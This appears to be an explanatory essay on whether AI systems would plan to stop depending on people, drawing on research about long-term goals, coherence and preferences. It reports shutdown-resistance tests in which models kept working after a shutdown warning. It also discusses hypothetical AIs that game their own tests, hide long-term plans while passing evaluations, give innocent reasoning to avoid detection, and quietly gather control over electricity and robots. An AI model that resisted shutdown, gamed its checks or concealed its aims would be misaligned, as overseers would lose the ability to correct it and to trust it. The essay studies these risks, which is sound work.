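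*MerchantBench* compares language models with people at running a simulated online shop, based on 98,843 real product records. Eight models managed the shop for 365 simulated days, in 48 runs overall. They had to follow each order over time and revisit earlier decisions, because the results of a sale came in late. The best set-up ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

Both simulations give faster feedback than the probe project, which makes them easier in that respect. A shopkeeper who sets a bad price sees poor sales within days or weeks, whereas an AI that stored the wrong spare part might not find out until it needed the part in year thirty. The agents are also pursuing a goal set out in their instructions, so a high balance at the end of the year is evidence that an agent can stay organised, but not that it would prepare for a second year nobody had mentioned.

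### Predicting a chaotic world

An AI might carry out any plan flawlessly and still be unable to choose a good one, because it can't predict what will happen. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that extra intelligence adds little to long-term strategy. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one at predicting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks for later dates. Eventually the best model does no better than the seasonal average.

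Better information helps little in a chaotic system because small errors grow exponentially. In a hypothetical weather forecast whose error doubles every three days, the error grows about a thousandfold in thirty days. If an error that large makes the forecast useless, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by thirty days. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only another thirty days.

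Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are similarly unpredictable because so many people's decisions affect one another. They therefore doubt the value of "three-dimensional chess", their term for strategies with too many branches for a person to follow. They compare an AI adviser, which suggests decisions and explains how each would improve something measurable, with an AI chief executive, whose strategy nobody can check until it is finished. They expect AI to excel as an adviser or engineer rather than as a chief executive.

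Barak and Edelman cite figures for Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, but the executives earned roughly three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to long-range decisions, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1%.

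The figures are suggestive at best, because they cover only the narrow range of human ability and companies choose executives for charm, experience and connections as well as foresight. A commenter on the essay also disputed how it sorts occupations. Scientists, the commenter argued, often follow programmes that take decades, such as the work that led from Richard Hamilton's ideas to Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, while many executives plan only for the next quarter.

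Another critic objects to the use of chaos theory, because many chaotic systems settle into stable probabilities even though their details are unpredictable. For example, we can forecast that January in Oslo will be colder than July thirty years from now, even though we can't forecast the weather there on a given day. The critic adds that different processes run at different speeds, and that a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what has to happen sooner.

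This reply is strong when applied to dependence. The AI with the probe knows that its chips will wear out within several years, whoever runs the company. It can also see that a small risk of being shut down each year adds up to a large one over fifty years, without knowing which manager will try or when. If it could predict that its electricity company would fail in year twelve, it could sign a contract with another one in year eleven. Because it can't predict this, it has more reason to own a power station. Uncertainty is often a reason to keep spare parts and several suppliers, and a planner can arrange both without predicting any particular disaster.

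Barak and Edelman's argument works better against secret plans. An AI trying to build a chip factory in secret would have to predict how suppliers, inspectors and neighbours would behave over many years. A second commenter replied that an AI needs to find only one plan that works. But it would also have to know in advance which plan would work, since people might shut it down after the first failure.

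Barak and Edelman also say that the important contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by other AIs. To win, the AI would have to outperform people with excellent AI engineers and advisers, not just people as they are now. This matters if people resist, but there is no contest if the company is happy for its AI to buy repair robots because they save money.

### Goals that outlast a task

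An AI that gives little weight to the distant future would ignore a fifty-year plan even if it could easily carry it out. Researchers disagree about whether today's training methods produce goals that extend that far ahead.

Most training methods reward a model for what it achieves within a limited period, such as one conversation or one programming task. Carlsmith calls this period an episode and defines it as the time over which training actually pushes the model to get good results. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the episode ends. The AI with the probe would have such a goal if its training episodes lasted a week and it cared about pictures that arrive in fifty years.

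Barak and Edelman doubt that these goals will appear reliably. They describe an AI software developer that gets a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests, and that is later allowed to write the tests too. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and then pass every later test easily. They argue that it would not do this, because its training rewarded each task separately and never taught it to give up reward on one task to gain more on another.

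They offer a simpler example from GPT-3, a language model that learned to predict the next word. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" ten times, another "blah" is very easy to predict. A model optimizing its predictions over a whole page could therefore start writing "blah", making some bad predictions at first but good ones afterwards. GPT-3 does not do that, because its training improved one prediction at a time.

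One of the two main replies is Carlsmith's suggestion that a model might acquire a long-term goal simply because nothing in its training gave the goal a time limit. A model that learned to raise a shop's profits over a simulated month might come to value the shop's profits over any length of time. As long as this never lowered its score within a month, training would not penalize it.

The other reply is more troubling. A model that has a long-term goal and understands that training could change it has a reason to score well, to protect the goal. A critic of Barak and Edelman points out that a very wide range of long-term goals would therefore lead to good scores, whereas only a narrow range of short-term goals would. If training picks more or less at random from the goals that score well, it will often pick a long-term one. But a model with such a goal has to work out that scoring well now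 will serve that goal later, and a model whose goal is simply to do the task does not. Training might favour the more direct motive, and counting possible goals doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

Soares, who worked on the formal model of taking resources, thinks that ability and desire are more closely linked than this debate assumes. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he considers tasks such as new kinds of large engineering projects, where success requires repeatedly finding ways around obstacles. Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An AI that could do such projects would therefore want things in this sense, which Soares says seems nearly tautological to him.

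Critics replied that the AI itself need not have the desire. A language model might repeatedly answer the question "How could I achieve this, given what has gone wrong?" while a person or a simple program carried out its suggestions. Together they would overcome obstacles, but the model would want nothing beyond answering each question. One critic compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting him towards a long-term goal. A defender of Soares answered that an AI which wants whatever its instructions tell it to want still wants something, even if people can easily control it.

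Both sides could accept that an AI managing a year-long project has to behave as though it wanted the project to succeed. It would then have some reason to secure its electricity for that year. Soares's argument doesn't imply that the AI would still want anything after the project ended, or that it would want the same thing in its next project. An AI given a new goal every week could pursue each one very persistently and still have no reason to build a power station that would take three years to complete.

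A company with a fifty-year mission would want an AI with a lasting goal, but it would have trouble training that goal directly. Barak and Edelman explain that if each action carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of actions. With a 1% risk per action, a model would reach a reward 1,000 actions away about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would almost never learn from success. The company would have to train the AI on shorter projects and hope that it generalised, treating "be ready in year fifty" in the same way as "be ready on Friday".

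### Training for short-term reward

Developers could try to get the benefits of planning without giving an AI its own stake in the distant future. *MONA* (2025) proposes a method for this, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model to increase the total reward over a series of steps:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Under MONA, the model instead learns to maximise a separate sum at every step t:

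r^I_t + r^A_t

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved future prospects. Only the overseer, not the training process, looks ahead to later steps.

Suppose the software developer that writes its own tests earns a reward of 1 for an honest test, which leads to an average reward of 0.7 on each of the next ten tasks. A faulty test earns 0 but leads to a reward of 1 on each of those tasks. With these invented numbers, training that adds up all the rewards favors the faulty test, by 10 to 8. Under MONA, the model's choice of test affects only the reward for that step, so training favors the honest test, by 1 to 0. If the overseer also approves of thorough tests because they will be useful later, the model has a reason to write them, even though it gains nothing from their later use.

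The AI with the probe could learn to prepare for year fifty in this way. If an engineer understood why it was buying spare chips and approved, the AI would learn to buy them. It would have no reason to learn to buy things whose purpose the engineer could not see, because those purchases would earn no approval and their eventual benefit would not count in its training. People could then encourage a better receiver but refuse to approve a private power station. The AI might carry out parts of a far-sighted plan, but the engineer would be the one who cared about the future.

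With this method, an AI could still learn to mislead the overseer in a single step, for example by making a bad purchase look useful. *MONA* treats this as a reasonable trade-off, because a single-step trick is easier to deal with than one spread over many steps. Removing the reward for long-term scheming also doesn't prove that a model has no long-term goals, since it might have acquired them by generalising, as Carlsmith suggests.

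MONA also limits the useful foresight an AI can learn to what its overseer can recognise. An AI that saw a real danger to the receiver in year forty would get no approval for preparing for it if the engineer couldn't follow the reasoning. Companies will be more willing to accept that limit if Barak and Edelman are right that most of the value of AI will come from systems with short-term goals, because they would then give up little by using short-sighted AIs. But if AIs trained on the results of whole projects turn out to be much better at running them, a company with a fifty-year mission will be tempted to train its AI that way.

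## Whether more capable AI models behave more coherently

To end its dependence on people, an AI needs some coherence. Coherence is the degree to which its choices fit one stable set of goals. Training an AI on whole projects would not help the company much if the AI pursued one aim in March and another in June. For example, if it bought a power station in spring and sold it in summer to pay for faster chips, it would depend on people as much as before, however well it had negotiated both deals.

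Krueger and Grace discussed in general terms whether greater intelligence would bring coherence. Other researchers have tried to measure the relationship. Some found that larger models have more coherent preferences, and others found that larger models are sometimes less coherent in their mistakes. Both findings can be true because one is about preferences and the other is about mistakes.

### The hot mess hypothesis

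The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the "hot mess" theory of intelligence. He argued that fears about superintelligence usually assume it would be much more coherent than any person or institution, yet people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He also argued that when language models misbehave, their behaviour changes with chance or small differences in the wording of a request, and they are almost never pursuing some other clear goal. He expects that the more complex a system becomes, the harder it will be to keep its behaviour directed at one goal.

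He tested the idea on 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, including one of those four, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them the hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entities on both qualities, so their beliefs about how the two relate could not easily shape the result.

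Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, the entities that one group thought more intelligent usually seemed less coherent to the other group. AI models also came out far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. However, the rankers agreed closely about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein says this should make us suspicious about what the coherence question measured, and he describes the survey as a pilot.

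The wording may explain the disagreement. It combined three questions: how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commentator pointed out that the first two favour anything with one simple aim, so a thermostat would rank as more coherent than Google. The third concerns self-defeating behaviour, such as repeatedly making commitments and abandoning them. An AI that ran a data centre, traded electricity and analysed pictures might rank below a thermostat on the first two questions and still never undermine itself.

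Another explanation, Sohl-Dickstein suggests, is that people fail to understand the reasons of more intelligent creatures. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we can explain less of what it does. He also accepts that the trend might reverse if sufficiently intelligent entities used their intelligence to become more coherent. He would take it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together.

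A less coherent AI could still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A hypothetical AI with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8. One with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effective capability of 30, so it would be better placed to replace its technicians. Critics of the hypothesis made the same point about the United States Congress, which ranked among the least coherent institutions in the survey. They argued that if Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would still gather useful resources. They also noted that the fate of gorillas depends on people, even though people constantly sabotage themselves.

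### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein wanted researchers to measure coherence rather than rely on opinions about it. He later joined a group that did this for AI models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked each model the same question many times and checked whether it made the same mistake each time or different ones.

They divided the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the separate attempts scatter around that average:

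Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

For a set of questions, they divide the total variance by the total error. A value of 0 means the mistakes are all consistent, and a value of 1 means they are all inconsistent. Suppose the AI with the probe should order spare chips from supplier A. If it orders from supplier B in all 30 attempts, its error is all bias. If it picks a different supplier almost every time, much of its error is variance.

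Hägele and colleagues compare consistent errors to the pursuit of a wrong goal, and scattered errors to industrial accidents. In a blog post about their paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Error-incoherence concerns the make-up of the errors, not their size, so it can rise while a model gets better in every respect. Here are two models with invented scores:

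| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Better | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% |

The better model has less bias, and its attempts vary less. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell faster than its variance.

A test that a model can only pass or fail shows how strong this effect can be. If the model passes with probability p, the definitions give:

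Error = 1 − p

Bias² = (1 − p)²

Variance = p(1 − p)

Error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

So on a single test of this kind, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. It is 10% for a model that passes 3 times in 30 and 90% for one that passes 27 times in 30, although the variance is 0.09 in both cases. Over many tests, error-incoherence tracks the pass rate less closely, because it also depends on whether the model keeps failing the same tests.

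### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025 that write out their working before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and 500 software repairs that unit tests check automatically. The models also answered questions about topics such as being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten prompts with different sets of example questions and made three attempts with each, so the answers varied partly because of the prompt and partly by chance.

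The clearest finding is that variance made up more of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every type of task. But models also reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues then split attempts at the same question into those longer and shorter than the median. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

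A critic doubted that this removes the problem. For some questions, a short argument might support only one of the answers, while a longer argument could support several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question rather than the model. Another result counts against the idea that thinking longer makes a model inconsistent. When the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long attempts may instead be ones where the model had already run into difficulty.

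In one example related to dependence, the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, and it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical. But if 30 copies of the model had each acted on its own answer, they would have worked against one another.

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but error-incoherence did not rise for Meta's Llama 3 on the hardest of these questions.

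The critic complained that the paper's abstract emphasised the exceptions, since larger Gemma 3 models had lower error-incoherence in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the relationship is complex, but that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. The data from these models fit that claim, but they offer little support for the stronger hypothesis that intelligence makes agents less coherent.

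### Models that imitate an optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of their own to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches step by step for the best value of something. Here it looked for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

The bowl's lowest point is b, and the matrix A determines its shape, which was much steeper in some directions than in others. The optimiser always moved downhill by a step of fixed length. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths and used most of them for training. They then let each model take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, following its own predictions. A model would show bias if it always stopped at the same wrong place, and variance if its stopping places were scattered.

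Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The reverse order would be worrying, because an AI would become a reliable planner while it still had the wrong goal.

The critic replied that the small models were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. This seems right, since every path in the training data led towards b and there was no other goal to learn. The experiment shows that long sequences are hard to carry out steadily, but it can't show which goals an AI would learn from training that left its goal unclear.

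### Averaging many attempts

Averaging reduces scatter. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and the bias stayed the same. For a group of E attempts:

Error-incoherence = (Variance / E) / (Bias² + Variance / E)

The better model in the table above has an error-incoherence of 80%. Averaging 16 of its attempts would reduce that to 20%.

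The researchers consider this impractical for actions in the world, because an AI usually can't undo one attempt to make another. But it could average its decisions before it acts, so scatter is a smaller obstacle to choosing a plan than to carrying it out. The AI with the probe could ask 16 copies of itself whether to buy a power station and follow the majority. It would find it harder to do this for every turn of a screwdriver during a repair.

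### What errors show about goals

The critic's main objection was that an AI's error-incoherence reveals little about its goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 100%, but the critic saw no reason to conclude that it would not steadily pursue goals that harm people. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would still be safer than one whose errors were mostly bias, because any goal it pursued that nobody had trained into it would probably differ between copies and change over time.

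His answer assumes that an AI's unwanted goals show up as errors on the test's tasks, but they might not. An AI that answered nearly every science question correctly could also want to avoid being retrained, and researchers couldn't tell this from its few wrong answers about chemistry. After the criticism, the researchers revised their blog post to clarify that they had not measured how consistent a model is when it succeeds. They also changed the paper's term from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence".

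Deception makes the gap wider. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would produce bias, because it would keep causing the same unwanted outcome. But the bias would appear only once the AI acted on that goal. Until then, it might behave well on every test to gain trust, and the researchers would record hardly any error.

A defender of the paper argued that its results might still matter. Many people who fear superintelligence expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. A capable planner with the wrong goal would keep pursuing the same wrong outcome, so its failures should be consistent. If the failures of capable models are mostly inconsistent, that counts against this expectation. The defender thought the evidence was extremely weak but relevant, which seems fair for models and tasks of this kind.

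Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves through a vast space of possible states, and only a tiny fraction of systems that do this act as optimisers of one fixed objective. The critic replied that only a tiny fraction produce grammatical English either, and training achieves that. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison. He argued that every useful property takes hard work to train, and that AI companies work on reducing errors in general, not on making the remaining errors scattered or consistent.

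Another commentator objected that the paper treats at least three kinds of failure as one. An AI may lose track of something it read long before, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and choose badly because of its values. The AI with the probe might forget that its electricity contract ends in year twelve, never check the date, or know the date and disregard it. To tell these apart, he suggested repeating the forgotten fact just before the decision, and then giving the AI a way to ask for more information. He would attribute any remaining failures to its values. He expected most scattered errors to be memory lapses. If so, an AI with good notes could become much more coherent without any change in its values.

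### When the reward itself is wrong

The paper's own caveat about rewards is the most important one for the question of dependence. Hägele and colleagues divide bias further:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec)

The first term is how far the model's average behaviour is from its training objective. The second is how far that objective is from what the developers intended. The researchers believe the second term was negligible in their experiments, because the answers treated as correct really were correct. They worry that this term would come to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, since better training reduces the other errors but not this one.

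Suppose the company wants pictures from the probe but rewards its AI for every hour that the data centre runs. With invented numbers, an early model might have a Bias(mesa) of 0.1, a Bias(spec) of 0.2 and a variance of 0.20. Its squared bias is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 69%. In a later model, Bias(mesa) and variance both fall to 0.01, while Bias(spec) stays at 0.2. Error-incoherence is then about 18%. The later model rarely fails, but when it does, it fails in the same direction, by keeping the data centre running when the company wants to shut it down. A company could unintentionally create a consistent motive for independence in this way.

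### Preferences that fit a single ranking

Other researchers have looked for coherence in models' preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders.

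They then looked for utilities that would predict the choices. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², so that:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

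Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller, appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if choices were made by tossing a coin. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to its expected utility.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for instrumental values. They wrote 20 scenarios in which one situation was more likely than another to lead to a good result. Larger models valued the situations more closely in line with those chances, and the effect disappeared when the researchers made the chances unrealistic. This is evidence that a model can value something as a means to an end, as the dependence argument requires. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with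 the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Like Gallow's Sia, an AI that acted on this preference would have a reason to avoid relying on people who could retrain it. But they say the finding does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. They also found that larger models were more averse to gaining power by force.

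Their test of patience is harder to interpret. Models chose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that these models give considerable weight to the distant future. But a hyperbolic curve can be steep or shallow, so its shape alone doesn't show how patient a model is. Hyperbolic discounting also leads agents to cancel their plans, as with the robots due in year 25, so on this measure larger models were less consistent over time. The main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

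### Whether the preferences are real

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the main conclusions of *Utility Engineering* did not hold up when a model could also choose indifference. Their objection resembles Thornley's point about completeness, because a forced choice assumes that the model can rank any two outcomes.

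Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues had averaged over both orders, which stops the order from favouring one outcome. But a model that always picked the first option would then appear indifferent between the outcomes, when in fact it had ignored their content.

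*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the test on seven newer models, with outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy, and confirms the basic finding. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, and no model scored below 88% on any topic. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did about as well as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, so a consistent ranking no longer seems to require a very capable model. But the preferences that models state do not necessarily work as incentives when they act, which the paper's subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap".

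A ranking also contains less information than a plan needs. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If someone would pay £10 for a mug and £25 for a lamp, they should be willing to trade the lamp for the mug plus £15. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and the researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them.

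The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about their own. But it shows that a model could rank outcomes consistently and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. For the AI with the probe, whether repair robots are worth building depends on how much it prefers success to failure, not just on which it prefers.

Averaging helps explain how the same model could look coherent in *Utility Engineering* and incoherent in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Suppose a model prefers a power station to a better receiver in 70% of attempts. Its average preference may fit into a single ranking. But if it made the choice afresh every morning, its choice would differ from the previous day's about two days in five.

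### Plans that run for months

Neither line of research tested an AI on a plan that takes months. In *Utility Engineering*, the models answered separate questions, and their answers had no consequences for them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, they had at most an hour and 250 messages for each software repair. None of these experiments tested whether an AI still wanted the same thing after three months, with new managers and a smaller budget. METR's task time horizons also do not show whether a model would keep a goal without reminders.

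Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, such as a correct answer or a set of tests, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals. Researchers using a similar method to study dependence would have to choose carefully which outcome to compare. They could run 30 copies of an agent for a simulated year and record what each one bought. If one copy bought a solar farm, another a gas turbine and a third a warehouse of batteries, the purchases would look inconsistent, but every copy would need the electricity company less.

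## What each view predicts, and what AI agents have done so far

If an AI bought a solar farm, the purchase alone wouldn't show why. The AI might want to depend less on the electricity company, its owner might have told it to cut the power bill, or it might have misread a price list and be about to sell the farm again. Testing the views about dependence therefore means looking at what AIs do over time and in different circumstances.

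### Four predictions

If the five premises are true of an AI, it will be strategic. It will cooperate with people while it needs them, because a quarrel could interrupt its supplies, and it will steadily reduce its dependence on them. In year three, the AI with the probe might do everything its managers ask. It might also recommend that they buy repair robots, and give honest reasons for doing so. By year twelve it might not need technicians, and by year thirty it might not need an electricity company.

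A short-sighted AI would show no lasting interest in independence. It might protect what it needed for its current task, and even resist being interrupted, but it would not prepare for anything after that task.

A capable but erratic AI might understand a power grid well enough to run it and still break it. It could damage what it depends on by accident, or because it was wrong about what would help it.

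In the last prediction, which matches what Cotra expects, people themselves end AI's dependence on humans, without any AI having to plan it or even want it. Companies automate power stations, chip factories and repairs because it is profitable, until the machines can run without people.

| Prediction | What people would see early | What would count against it | Precautions it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
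| A strategic AI reduces its dependence | Reliable work, with a steady preference for options that leave it needing people less, even at some cost | An AI with a distant goal repeatedly ignores cheap, permitted ways to need people less | Checks on what AIs buy, build and recommend; limits on what they control; agreements that make cooperation worthwhile |
| A short-sighted AI shows no lasting interest | Some resistance to interruption during a task, and none afterwards | Preparations that pay off only after the task ends | Clear instructions about stopping; short tasks; no shared notes between runs |
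| An erratic AI damages what it depends on | Outages, wasted supplies and failures that differ from one attempt to the next | Failures that consistently leave the AI with more control | Backups, narrow permissions, and people who can take over the controls |
| Companies automate for profit | Fewer people in power, chips and repair, starting where automation pays best | Automation stalls where it would be profitable | Counting the people AI still needs; keeping human skills and off switches; rules that bind all companies |

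More than one of these predictions could come true. For example, companies might automate chip factories while a strategic AI encouraged them and an erratic AI caused power cuts.

A strategic AI would have trouble hiding an industry of its own. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would notice ordinary robot factories and attack them before they were finished. The essay then imagines an AI that secretly rules one country through human figureheads while robots there build more robots. It suggests this might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. But the industry would eventually have to be comparable in size to the whole world economy, which even a government would struggle to hide.

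Cotra concludes that an AI trying to take over the world in the near future would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for those steps. But an AI might get a robot factory by giving the owner good business advice, so inspectors would also have to ask who proposed the factory and whether the reasons for it are sound.

### When companies end the dependence

In an online argument about whether AIs' need for people keeps people safe, one commenter compared AI to Uber. Uber needed human drivers to make money, but it still tried to develop driverless cars so that it would no longer need them. The drivers needed Uber too, and they kept working for it despite its plans.

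The comparison with Uber works for a strategic AI, but it fits automation for profit better, because Uber's managers wanted driverless cars and its software played no part in the decision. A power company that replaced its engineers with robots would also be following its own plans, whatever the goals of the AI running the robots.

How far profit would push automation is less clear. In the Asterisk conversation, Lee said that companies would save the salaries of thousands of workers by removing people from chip factories, but he doubted that they would make huge profits unless the factories also ran much faster. Cotra replied that most of the gain would come from having more factories. AI companies already order more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can easily supply, and she expects demand to keep exceeding production.

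Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he suspected that too few people had the necessary tacit knowledge. He thought companies had probably already automated most of the routine work. If he is right, companies have the strongest reason to automate the jobs that are hardest to automate.

The incentive may also be weaker further up the supply chain. A mine that sells only a little of its output to chipmakers gains less from the AI boom than a chip factory does. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would spread to such places without anyone designing a machine for each job. She compares this to software. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess with specialized methods, but later automated programming, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on very broad data. She adds that AI companies could take over more of the chain themselves if suppliers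 were slow to automate.

Lee instead expects companies to pair specialised machines with people who do what the machines cannot, and to expand by adding more such pairs. If specialised machines spread quickly but humanoid robots remained rare, Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficient AI, while Lee would take it as a sign that people were keeping an essential role.

Watching AIs for suspicious behaviour would not slow this kind of automation, because people would approve every step. Counting how many people AI still needs, and keeping some of them in practice, would be more useful. But a company that paid technicians it no longer needed would have higher costs than its rivals, so a rule requiring this would probably have to apply to every company.

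### Telling patience from the absence of a motive

As long as an AI depends on people, a patient strategist and an AI with no interest in independence can behave the same way. Suppose two AIs are waiting for the probe's pictures. One plans to become independent when it can do so safely, and the other has never considered it. For the first ten years, both maintain the receiver, answer questions and accept new instructions. The strategist cooperates because an early attempt at independence would fail and might get it shut down.

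When companies automate for profit, it is even harder to tell an AI that plans to stop depending on humans from one that has no such plan. The weather AI's best plan was to wait while companies automated the supply chain, and from the outside, waiting looks the same as having no plan.

Good behaviour is therefore evidence against a hidden plan only to the extent that an AI with such a plan would have been likely to behave badly. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that an AI is a strategist, and they test it n times. A strategist gives itself away in each test with probability d, and an AI without a plan never looks like one. If the AI passes every test:

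P(strategist) = 0.1 × (1 − d)^n / [0.1 × (1 − d)^n + 0.9]

Ten clean tests reduce the probability from 10% to about 1.2% if d = 20%, but only to about 9.1% if d = 1%. These figures hold only if each test gives the strategist a new chance to slip. If it recognises all ten as tests, the last nine provide almost no further evidence.

A better test would give the two AIs reasons to choose differently. Researchers could offer an AI cheap electricity that its managers control or more expensive electricity that it controls itself, and vary how long its goal lasts. If the AI paid extra for control only when its goal was decades away, it would be planning for the distant future. If it also paid extra when its goal was due within days, it might just like being in control, or might not have thought about the difference.

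Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This can reveal a motive that behaviour alone does not, but only if the AI writes down its real reasons. An AI that suspected a trap could choose the cheap electricity and give an innocent explanation.

Bad behaviour can mislead people too. An AI that blocks its own shutdown looks like the strategist, but it may only be trying to finish its task. The shutdown experiments show why this difference matters.

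### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reported that some models would interfere with a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines the results of a later paper on these tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. In the tests, thirteen models solved mathematics problems one at a time, running a command to request each one. Partway through, a message warned them that the next request would switch them off. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

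OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. That fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

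The best-known reply is that the models had conflicting instructions. They were told to solve all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from doing so, without being told clearly which came first. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave three leading models clearer instructions, which also explained how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. The models still complied when told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is when a model that wanted to survive for its own sake should have resisted most strongly.

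The DeepMind researchers also tried the original instructions with the shutdown moved to the end of the task, and the models then complied every time. This variation is the most relevant to the question of dependence because unfinished work no longer gave the models a reason to resist. If the models had an aim that outlasted the task, it was too weak to affect their behaviour. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the situation was a trick, so the model may not have believed it would really be switched off.

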